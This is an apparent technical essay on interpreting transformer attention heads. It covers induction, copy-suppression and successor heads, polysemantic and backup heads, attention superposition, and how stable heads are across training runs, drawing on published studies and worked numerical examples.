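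AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for the softmax and for the multiplication of attention weights by values, so that relevance can pass through the scores as well as the values. Relevance also passes through the feed-forward layers, which attention maps leave out. AttnLRP takes roughly one forward and one backward pass per output token. AT2 needs less compute, but only after it has been trained.

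None of these methods provides a neutral standard for judging attention. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace such disagreements to differences between the methods, such as how each represents a missing token or divides a layer's relevance among its inputs. A low correlation between attention and integrated gradients could therefore come from the blank text used as the baseline for integrated gradients as easily as from the attention weights. Ablation measures a real change in the output, but deleting a word, replacing it with padding and blocking attention to it can produce different rankings of the same tokens.

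## What a single head does across many texts

A name such as "retrieval head" makes a model with a thousand heads easier to describe. It also implies that the head will behave the same way on texts nobody has examined, but researchers who check this on ordinary text often find that it does not.

### How heads get their names

To name a head, researchers usually start with a prompt that should bring out a particular pattern. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a search for heads that continue repeated text. The researchers plotted the attention maps of all the heads in one layer for "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" and picked two candidates that seemed to attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The next step is to turn the pattern into a score that a program can compute for every head, and to label the highest-scoring heads.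 On Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models, a user can find induction heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B by sorting its 192 heads by a precomputed score.

A prompt full of repeated names shows little about a head beyond how it handles repeated names. The score measures only the expected pattern, so a head can score highly and still do something else on most text. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects that this practice produces a dictionary of separate head labels and obscures how heads relate to one another.

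### Induction heads and the induction score

"Induction head" is probably the most successful of these labels. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If the current token is A, and B followed A earlier, the head attends to that B and raises the score of B as the next token. Because the tokens are random, the head can't do this by guessing which word would fit.

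For a sequence of n random tokens that appears twice, one can write the induction score as

score = (1/n) Σ A[t, t − n + 1], with the sum over t = n + 1, …, 2n

The token at position t in the second copy also appears at t − n in the first, so t − n + 1 is the position just after its earlier occurrence. A head that puts all its attention there scores 1. With n = 25, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.03. Olsson and colleagues compute this score on 25 random tokens repeated four times and call it the prefix-matching score. They also compute a copying score from −1 to 1, which measures how strongly the head's output favours the attended token over the other tokens in the sample. The label therefore depends on the head's output as well as its attention map, whereas many other labels depend on the attention map alone.

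In models with more than one layer, induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models without feed-forward layers, ablations suggest these heads account for almost all of that ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

The definition of an induction head does not capture everything such a head does, even in a small model. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing an induction head's attention scores in a two-layer model with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference between the intact model and one without the head. Matching two preceding tokens as well as one recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

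Larger models have heads that pass the test but also do more than copy. Olsson and colleagues describe three in a 13-billion-parameter model.

| Behaviour on other text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies repeated passages | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Matches words between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches lines by category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

In lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. When tested on such lines, the third head gave about 65% of its attention from the colon to earlier lines of the same category. This head has the highest prefix-matching score of the three, so the score alone would not identify the head that seems to do only literal copying.

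These extra behaviours are closely related to induction, since copying English is a special case of translating it. But the test can also miss heads. The post *some common confusion about induction heads* reports heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on the context but have low induction scores. It also warns that "induction head" can mean either the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues worked out in a two-layer model or the behaviour on repeated tokens, and a high score in a large model establishes only the behaviour.

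*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of heads, called concept induction heads, that a token-level score tends to miss. Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, ordinary induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Concept induction heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where the residual stream is more likely to hold the meaning of the whole word.

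To find concept heads, researchers copied the output of one head at a time from a run on repeated text into a run where the first half of the text had different tokens. If this raised the probability of the second token of the next word, the head was probably carrying the whole word. The heads that scored highest on this measure were mostly different from those that scored highest at copying single random tokens. Ablating the concept heads made the model worse at translating and finding synonyms, but not at copying random tokens. When 32 token-level heads were ablated instead, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

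The two groups overlap somewhat. Head 2 in layer 11 ranked third for copying single tokens, but it also attended to "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word.

### Induction heads that match sounds and meanings

Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of single heads on ordinary text. It describes a viewer that shows a head's strongest examples from a large dataset, and uses it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. It computes the induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens. By this measure, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely.

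One middle-layer head attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so this was not literal induction. To find out what the head had matched, Luger and colleagues split the residual stream into features, directions that a separately trained model associates with recognisable properties of the text. Suppose the stream is Σ aᵢ fᵢ at the query position and Σ bⱼ gⱼ at the key position, where the f and g vectors are features and the a and b values are their strengths. Leaving aside the scaling by √d, the attention score is then

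q[t]·k[s] = Σ Σ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q fᵢ)·(W_K gⱼ), with the sums over all i and j

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. For "gleam", the top pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the value-output circuit copied the attended token, here the line break, and only the matching was looser.

Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". A token-level score counts none of these matches, so a head that puts most of its attention on them can rank low.

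### A line-width head that also handles years

Earlier work had identified a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line length. On general text, Luger and colleagues found that the same head also links the pieces of split words, for example attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head links those as well, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776".

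Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so these three patterns might have been a single behaviour. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for its strongest token pairs and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. Line breaks, split words and years formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because directions with a lot of variation need not affect the attention score.

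A polysemantic head can still give later layers an unambiguous output. A single feed-forward neuron always writes along the same direction, so its output alone can't show which of several meanings applies. A head can write many different vectors, depending on the position it attends to, so later layers could distinguish a year from a line break by the direction of the head's output. Whether the line-width head works this way, or shares its behaviours with other heads (attention superposition), is an open question.

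A description of a head can also be wrong about some of the inputs it covers. The attention maps and the feature pairs both suggested that the head linked the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. A test on 20 random years would have a 77% chance of missing all 13 exceptions. But those years are common in modern writing, so the mistake would matter more on real text than that calculation suggests.

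### An answer-selection head with no quiz questions

Another head seemed to pick the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in HeadVis was a multiple-choice question. Such questions are a small part of the dataset, and Luger and colleagues think a whole head is unlikely to specialize in them.

The head's other uses resembled answer selection. In a two-speaker dialogue and a sentiment classification task, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it to the position where the model was about to mention it. This suggests that answer selection is one case of a more general behaviour, in which the head helps the model repeat something from the context.

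It is harder to tell whether this is a single behaviour. The plots that separated the line-width head's behaviours showed one continuous cloud for this head. But the features differed between kinds of text, so the head could also have many separate behaviours that follow the same template.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the feature for a correct answer by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that produced similar keys. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the similarity between their keys comes from the head's own weights. For the years in the line-width head, the same analysis found only other features about years.

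Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples this way and have no description precise enough to test on the rest of the dataset.

### A place-name head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between places, and sometimes between people and teams. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing on. This suggested that the head does not attend between things that belong together, so Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test this. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

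They then generated 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as being in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance. They call this behaviour same-set suppression.

The head works by reversing the sign of the similarity between a country and its own cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17. After the head's matrices turned these vectors into queries and keys, and after subtracting the average over countries or cities, a country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities.

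The head therefore lowers the scores of matching cities instead of raising those of foreign ones. Because the softmax normalizes the scores in each row, this increases the foreign city's share of the attention. If four matching cities have a score of −2 and the foreign city has a score of 0, and these are the only tokens in the row, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention and each of the others about 9%. If all five cities match, each gets 20%. A link between two places from the same region can therefore appear because no other token in the row has a higher score.

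That may be one reason why ordinary text was less clear than the test sentences. Some of the strongest examples linked places from one region with no odd one out, and others did not involve places. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. They also note that they studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between keys.

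### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

In one of the place-name head's examples, the token "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with weight 0.87. Someone looking at the attention map would probably dismiss this as noise or take "a" for an attention sink.

When the researchers split the attention score into pairs of features, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at "a". The passage, about a trip to Zambia, had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a", and the place-name head was responding to those features.

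Replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places supported this account. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, Lusaka. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. Same-set suppression explains why attention is so low with Zambia, but not why it is three times as high with Ivory Coast as the median. The direction of attention also differs from that in the test sentences, because here the head attends from the item that doesn't fit.

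The map gives an accurate weight for the position of "a", but the head attended there for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the word "a". As Abdelhalim and colleagues would predict, the position represented both its own token and a nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text. A reader using only maps would have to find a second one, from a head in an earlier layer, that shows a link from "a" to "chikumbuso".

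Attention rollout would include this indirect link, but it averages the heads in each layer. In a model with 32 heads per layer, the link would therefore contribute at most about 0.0002, even if the earlier head gave all its attention to "chikumbuso". The visible tokens are a better guide in early layers, where the line-width head's behaviours were easy to recognise.

### Copy suppression and successor heads

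Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small had two names before anyone studied it on ordinary text. Researchers called it a negative name mover after testing it on sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go shopping and Mary gives milk to someone. The model has to predict who receives the milk, and the head lowered the score of the right answer, "John". On repeated random tokens, it behaved like an anti-induction head, lowering the score of the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

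*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained both results with one behaviour. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about John and Mary, the predicted name is correct, so the same behaviour lowers the right answer's score.

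To measure how much of the head's role this covers, the researchers removed everything from its output except copy suppression and compared the result with removing its output entirely:

effect explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression kept) / (change with the head's output removed)

On a large collection of web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect. If removing the head's output moves the model's next-token probabilities an average of 1 unit from their original values, keeping only copy suppression moves them 0.23 units. McDougall and colleagues do not explain precisely when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

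A head can also help by suppressing a name. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected one head in each of three models based on how much the head suppressed the repeated, incorrect name in sentences of this kind.

| Model size | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on its score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410 million | 0.336 | −2.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.527 | −7.27 |

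The head in the largest model attended less to the name than the head in the smallest model did, but it lowered the name's score more. These heads were assigned their role based on one task, so the results don't show whether they suppress copying in general.

Examining a wider range of text had the opposite effect for the successor head, which turned out to have several roles. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". For each token in eight kinds of sequence, they calculated what a head would write if it attended only to that token. The head passed if the next item scored higher than every other item in that sequence, and a head that passed for more than half of the tokens counted as a successor head. This test does not measure where the head attends on real text.

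Gould and colleagues then tested the best-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from the model's training data. Succession, the behaviour that successor heads are named for, accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss, more than any other identified behaviour. The head also completed acronyms, writing "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", copied earlier tokens, and favoured later items in a sequence even when they were not the next one. Those three behaviours together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of the categories.

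### How common mixed heads are

The heads described so far may not be typical, because researchers chose them for their high scores or clear behaviour. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B on 100 excerpts from four novels. Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations by where it landed, for example on the previous token, on a token 9 to 16 positions back, or on the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Oskin did not count attention to sinks.

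One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of that head's attention. The two forms of induction that Oskin counted accounted for 3.4% of the attention across all heads.

A head can count as diffuse without being polysemantic, so these figures don't show that 1,005 heads are polysemantic. For example, a head that always attended from a pronoun to the person it refers to would do one thing, but at many distances, so it would count as diffuse. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure in attending to nearby tokens. The method can also make a polysemantic head look purer than it is. The line-width head attends to the previous token both in "interpretability" and in "1776", so Oskin's categories would count the two behaviours as the same operation.

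*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found several heads in translation models that each help with different language pairs and different relations between words, but it leaves the reason for future work. Such a head could be performing one general operation that is useful in all these cases, as the answer-selection head may be, or it could be performing several unrelated operations.

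### When a narrow label is still true

Researchers can defend a narrow label as a claim about one task. The line-width head does help to measure lines, regardless of what it does with years, and someone who cares only about line breaks may not need to know about its other behaviours. Similarly, "negative name mover" accurately described what the GPT-2 head did in sentences about John and Mary, and copy suppression explained that result without contradicting it.

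The defence works for inferences from the task to the head, but not from the head to the task. Suppose the answer-selection head is strongly active on 90% of multiple-choice questions and 2% of other texts, and that one text in 1,000 is a multiple-choice question. Then only about 4% of the texts on which it is strongly active are multiple-choice questions. A researcher who infers from the head's strong activity that the model is choosing between answers would nearly always be wrong, even though the label is accurate for multiple-choice questions.

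Relying on a narrow label is also risky when changing a model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablating a polysemantic head disrupts several functions at once. Removing the successor head to stop a model from continuing numbered lists would probably also affect its acronyms. A label can be wrong even about the task it names if the test prompts cover too little of that task, as the years after 1986 did.

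A broader label is not always better. "Attends to relevant content that the model is about to mention" is so general that few texts would clearly count against it. Copy suppression is also broad, but it specifies which token the head should attend to and how that token's score should change, so McDougall and colleagues could measure how much of the head's effect the description missed.

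## Functions shared between heads and heads that differ between training runs

A single head can be the wrong unit to study, even if it does only one thing. Other heads may perform the same function, or a function may exist only in the combined output of several heads. A function may also appear in a different head when the same model is trained again.

### Pruning studies

In 2019, Paul Michel and colleagues removed one head at a time from a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in 4 of those cases quality improved. They could prune about 20% of that model's heads, and 40% of the heads in BERT, before performance fell noticeably. That same year, Elena Voita and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model while encouraging it to switch off heads. It lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score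 that runs from 0 to 100, after 38 of its 48 encoder heads were gone. Most of the heads that survived longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or a grammatically related one.

If removing a head changes little, either the head contributes little or the rest of the model makes up for the loss. Pruning alone does not distinguish these cases. In the experiment by Voita and colleagues, the remaining heads could also learn the removed heads' functions during fine-tuning. The result also depends on the test, since a head's importance varies by task and domain (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026).

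### Backup heads

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a clear case of compensation when they tested GPT-2 Small on the sentences about John, Mary and the milk. A few "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and raise its score. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads began performing the same function.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads compensate when name movers are removed. In the intact model, the correct name leads the other name by 2.57 logits (a logit is a token's score before the final softmax). Removing the three main name movers lowers the lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

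To check that the rise matters, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57.

Testing heads one by one would miss most of these backups. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much removing each head changes the output, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much this effect grows. A head whose effect grows from 0.02 to 0.30 would rank well above one whose effect stays at 0.50. This ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

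They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. An attention map also comes from the intact model, so it can't reliably show which heads would take over if another head were ablated.

The method works less well outside this well-studied case. Across twelve tests involving four kinds of head, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the compensation each head actually provided.

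### Do backups switch on?

Compensation also occurs outside name movers. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Rushing and Nanda attributed up to 30% of a head's direct effect to the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Some of the rest came from neurons that normally erase part of what the head writes and erase less when the head is gone.

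"Backup" suggests a component that waits until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no switch is involved. They vary the strength of an upstream signal, λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the information that favours one answer, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a downstream component is then approximately

contribution = b + γλ

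with b and γ fixed. Suppose that b = 0.8 and γ = −0.5. The component contributes 0.3 in the intact model and 0.8 once the signal is gone. It seems to have switched on, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

In the main experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the rule, all with negative slopes.

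The measurements by Gong and colleagues fit this account reasonably well, although they call the backups dormant. The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers. The account may also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, because setting a component to zero changes its signal by a different amount on each prompt. But Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity and tested only one answer position, so the rule may not hold for most components or for longer answers.

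### Less compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether larger models compensate as much as small ones. They used the same kind of name task and removed the heads that retrieve the correct name. For each model they calculated

loss in the output = contribution removed − weaker suppression − backup − normalisation

The contribution removed is the amount the missing heads had directly added to the correct name's lead. Weaker suppression comes from copy-suppression heads, which subtract less from the correct name's score when the model predicts that name less strongly. Backup is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers.

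The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so the models were compared at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The table compares the smallest and largest models tested from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. The 12-billion-parameter model's repair is calculated from the loss that remained.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
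| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repaired by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss in the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The small model recovered slightly more than it lost, while the large one recovered about a quarter of its loss. Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. The large model applies little of it to begin with, so it gains little when the suppression weakens. Other heads also provide less backup in the large model. In a second comparison, with about 0.8 logits removed, other heads recovered 80% of the loss that remained after accounting for the change in suppression in the 410-million-parameter model and 9% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Gupta and colleagues also saw less net repair in larger OPT models.

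Most of the detailed work on backup heads used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. If backup is also weaker in larger models on other tasks, single-head ablations understate a head's direct contribution most in the small models that researchers study most closely. The evidence so far concerns name retrieval, so large models may still have strong backups for other functions.

### Functions that no single map shows

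With backup heads, each head still has a recognisable function. In attention superposition, a layer spreads its functions across heads, so a function may be visible only in the heads' combined output. Suppose two heads divide their attention as follows.

| Attended token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 1 + head 2 | Head 1 − head 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
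| Opening bracket | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comma | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose two heads in a layer each give half their attention to the previous word, and one gives the rest to a bracket while the other gives the rest to a comma. If both heads write the same content with the same sign along one direction of the residual stream, the layer's effective pattern along that direction is the sum of their patterns. If they write with opposite signs along another direction, the effective pattern there is the difference. A later layer that reads the second direction receives the difference between the bracket's content and the comma's, because the previous word's contributions cancel. The heads can combine in other proportions along other directions, so two heads can supply more than two patterns.

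Anthropic's toy model of attention superposition, a small artificial network, forms patterns as weighted sums in this way. Toy models show that this is possible, but Luger and colleagues doubt whether the existing ones capture anything that happens in real heads. In May 2026, they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. They would count a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head but clear from several together. The heads that track line width in Claude Haiku 3.5 do not qualify, because each can be understood alone.

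The indirect evidence is stronger. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multi-token transcoders, models that imitate a layer with a large set of features. Each feature has a strength z[s] at every source position and its own fixed weight c_h for each head. It moves information with the pattern

P[t,s] = Σ c_h A_h[t,s], with the sum over all heads h in the layer

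and its strength at the destination t is Σ P[t,s] z[s], summed over s. The weights can be negative, as in the last column of the table above.

They trained 100,000 such features on a layer of an 18-layer model, then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. This is good evidence that useful patterns combine several heads, but weaker evidence that those patterns can't be seen in individual heads. The restricted version would also be at a disadvantage if several heads simply shared a function, such as five heads that all attend to the previous token.

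In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show that heads share functions in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. They trained the split so that the model needs only a few pieces for each input and still works when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. A single piece can span all the heads in a layer.

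In one layer, a query piece and a key piece together produce attention to recent tokens, and both are active on nearly every token. One head in the layer looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it, while removing other query pieces made little difference. The heads seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, so together they may move more information than the standard head alone.

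The previous-token pattern is visible in individual maps, so this is not the example Luger and colleagues want. Bushnaq and colleagues use "superposition" only when a layer performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, and they do not claim to have shown that here.

### Units other than heads

If several heads can share one function and one head can perform several, researchers need a way to divide an attention layer other than by head. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them. When it is applied to the layer's output, it can assign separate features to the line breaks, split words and years that a polysemantic head handles. It can also represent a function that several heads perform jointly as one feature, because their outputs add up along one direction.

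Researchers have tried this on attention outputs and found features including ones for induction and succession. These features show what the layer wrote at the query position but not which earlier tokens it came from. Multi-token transcoders add that information. One of their features attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Low-Rank Sparse Attention learns new query-key circuits, each shared by a group of features.

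| Method | Source of the attention pattern | What it leaves whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | The model's heads, already combined | The entire step from source tokens to output |
| Multi-token transcoder | Weighted sums of the model's own maps | The process that forms each map |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | New query-key circuits | Those circuits, which are as complex as a head's |

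Luger and colleagues point out that all three methods let each feature write along only one direction. That suits a narrow function such as completing a fixed phrase. An induction head can copy almost any token, so these methods split its work among many features, though it may be better treated as one behaviour. In the multi-token transcoders, many induction features had almost the same weights on the heads, which suggests such a split. Jermyn and colleagues looked for separate groups of narrow functions and broad copying functions, but cluster sizes varied smoothly.

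Some functions may span more than one layer. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on each layer separately, with the same error. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention features extend across layers.

None of the three methods explains why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention maps from simple pairs of query and key features but could not match the originals closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they did achieve, and adding more barely improved it.

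Bushnaq and colleagues address the problem more directly by splitting each attention score into a sum over pairs of query and key pieces. The layer described above uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which gives 720 possible pairs. However, the pairs' contributions add up before the softmax, so one pair's effect on the final attention weight still depends on all the other tokens in the row.

For feed-forward layers, researchers can learn features that reproduce much of the layer's computation. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to do the same for an attention layer. They would like someone to split a polysemantic head, such as the line-width head, into heads that each have one behaviour and together reproduce the original head's output.

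### The same model trained again

A head can also be specific to one training run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 small decoder-only models from 26 designs, starting each copy of a design from different random weights. They trained 50 copies of each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 copies of each design with 12 layers.

Heads have no natural order within a layer, so head 3 in one copy need not correspond to head 3 in another. To compare two copies, the researchers turned each attention map into a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between the lists, averaged over 100 prompts. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the other copy. A head's stability is its average similarity to its best matches in all the other copies.

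In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but did not remove the dip. The dip was deeper in models with more layers. The heads in the middle layers also differed most from one another within a single model. High stability in early layers is therefore weaker evidence that individual heads recur between training runs than it seems, because if all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same attention map, any of them is a good match.

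Attention sinks could inflate these scores, because the method compares whole maps, including the first column. Suppose two heads each give 0.6 of their attention to the first token and 0.4 to a different later token. They agree on nothing except the sink, but the cosine similarity of their rows is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

which is almost the same as the average for the fifth layer. This does not show that sinks produced the result, since the heads in that layer may have had weaker sinks and more agreement elsewhere. It does mean that 0.70 is compatible with almost no agreement about the rest of the text. Comparing the maps again without the first row and column, with each row rescaled, would help to settle this.

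The causal mask inflates the scores too, especially on short prompts. A head that spreads its attention evenly and one that always attends to the previous token have a similarity of 0.68 on 5 tokens and 0.30 on 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but the mask would cause some of the fall even if the heads' behaviour did not depend on prompt length.

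The training algorithm also matters. AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay), made heads in the 8- and 12-layer models substantially more stable, with almost no change in prediction quality. This difference is harder to explain by the mask alone, because the compared models have the same design and see the same prompts, though weight decay could still have changed the strength of their attention sinks.

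Unstable heads can still be useful. In later layers, removing a head tended to have a larger effect if the head was hard to match between training runs, though the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, which may explain how copies with different heads make similar predictions. But the researchers measured similarity differently for the residual stream, so the sizes of the two scores are not directly comparable.

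### Predictable timing, unpredictable place

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention to the previous token throughout the training of nine copies each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest average attention that any head in the model gave to the previous token.

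In all the models, this value rose steeply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the copies and sizes explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started the rise slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. The layer containing the strongest head was less predictable. In the smallest model it was sometimes layer 3 and sometimes layer 4, and the depth varied even more between model sizes.

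Part of the regularity in timing comes from the shape of the curves, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Each curve also shows the maximum over heads, so a different head could lead at each checkpoint. Trott measured only attention, so heads that attend to the previous token in two copies might still produce different outputs.

Rivière and Trott's *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied a more complex function, in which a head attends from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, for example from "lamb" to "marinated". In the main copy of the 14-million-parameter model, head 2 in layer 3 gave the deciding word 0.76 of its attention on average. But in this test that word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head would also pass. The heads they had picked in this model were sensitive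 both to moving the deciding word and to changing its part of speech. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were much less sensitive to these changes.

### What "head 7 in layer 12" refers to

In a released model, "head 7 in layer 12" refers to the same head for anyone who has the weights. The label may also remain useful after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from those weights. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensating responses in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, though they looked at small components rather than whole heads.

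A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so knowing that a head is number 7 in one model doesn't help locate its counterpart in a copy trained from a new random start. Even if every copy formed that head in layer 12, and the layer had 32 heads, the chance of it being number 7 would be only 1 in 32. If it were equally likely to form in any of three such layers, the chance of finding it in the same layer with the same number would be about 1%.

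A claim about other models therefore has to identify a head by something other than its number. Trott suggests using what the head does, when it forms, its approximate depth, which other heads it works with, or where its weights lie in the space of possible weights. For example, someone could train a new copy to test the claim that models of this kind form a head that attends to the previous token within the first few billion training tokens.

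Even within one model, a single head may account for only part of a function. If head 7 moves the correct name to the end of the sentence but eight other heads can do the same, removing head 7 might barely change the answer. If the function is spread over the whole layer, as attention to recent tokens is in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the accurate claim is about the layer, and head 7 is just where the pattern is easiest to see.

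## How to test a claim about a head

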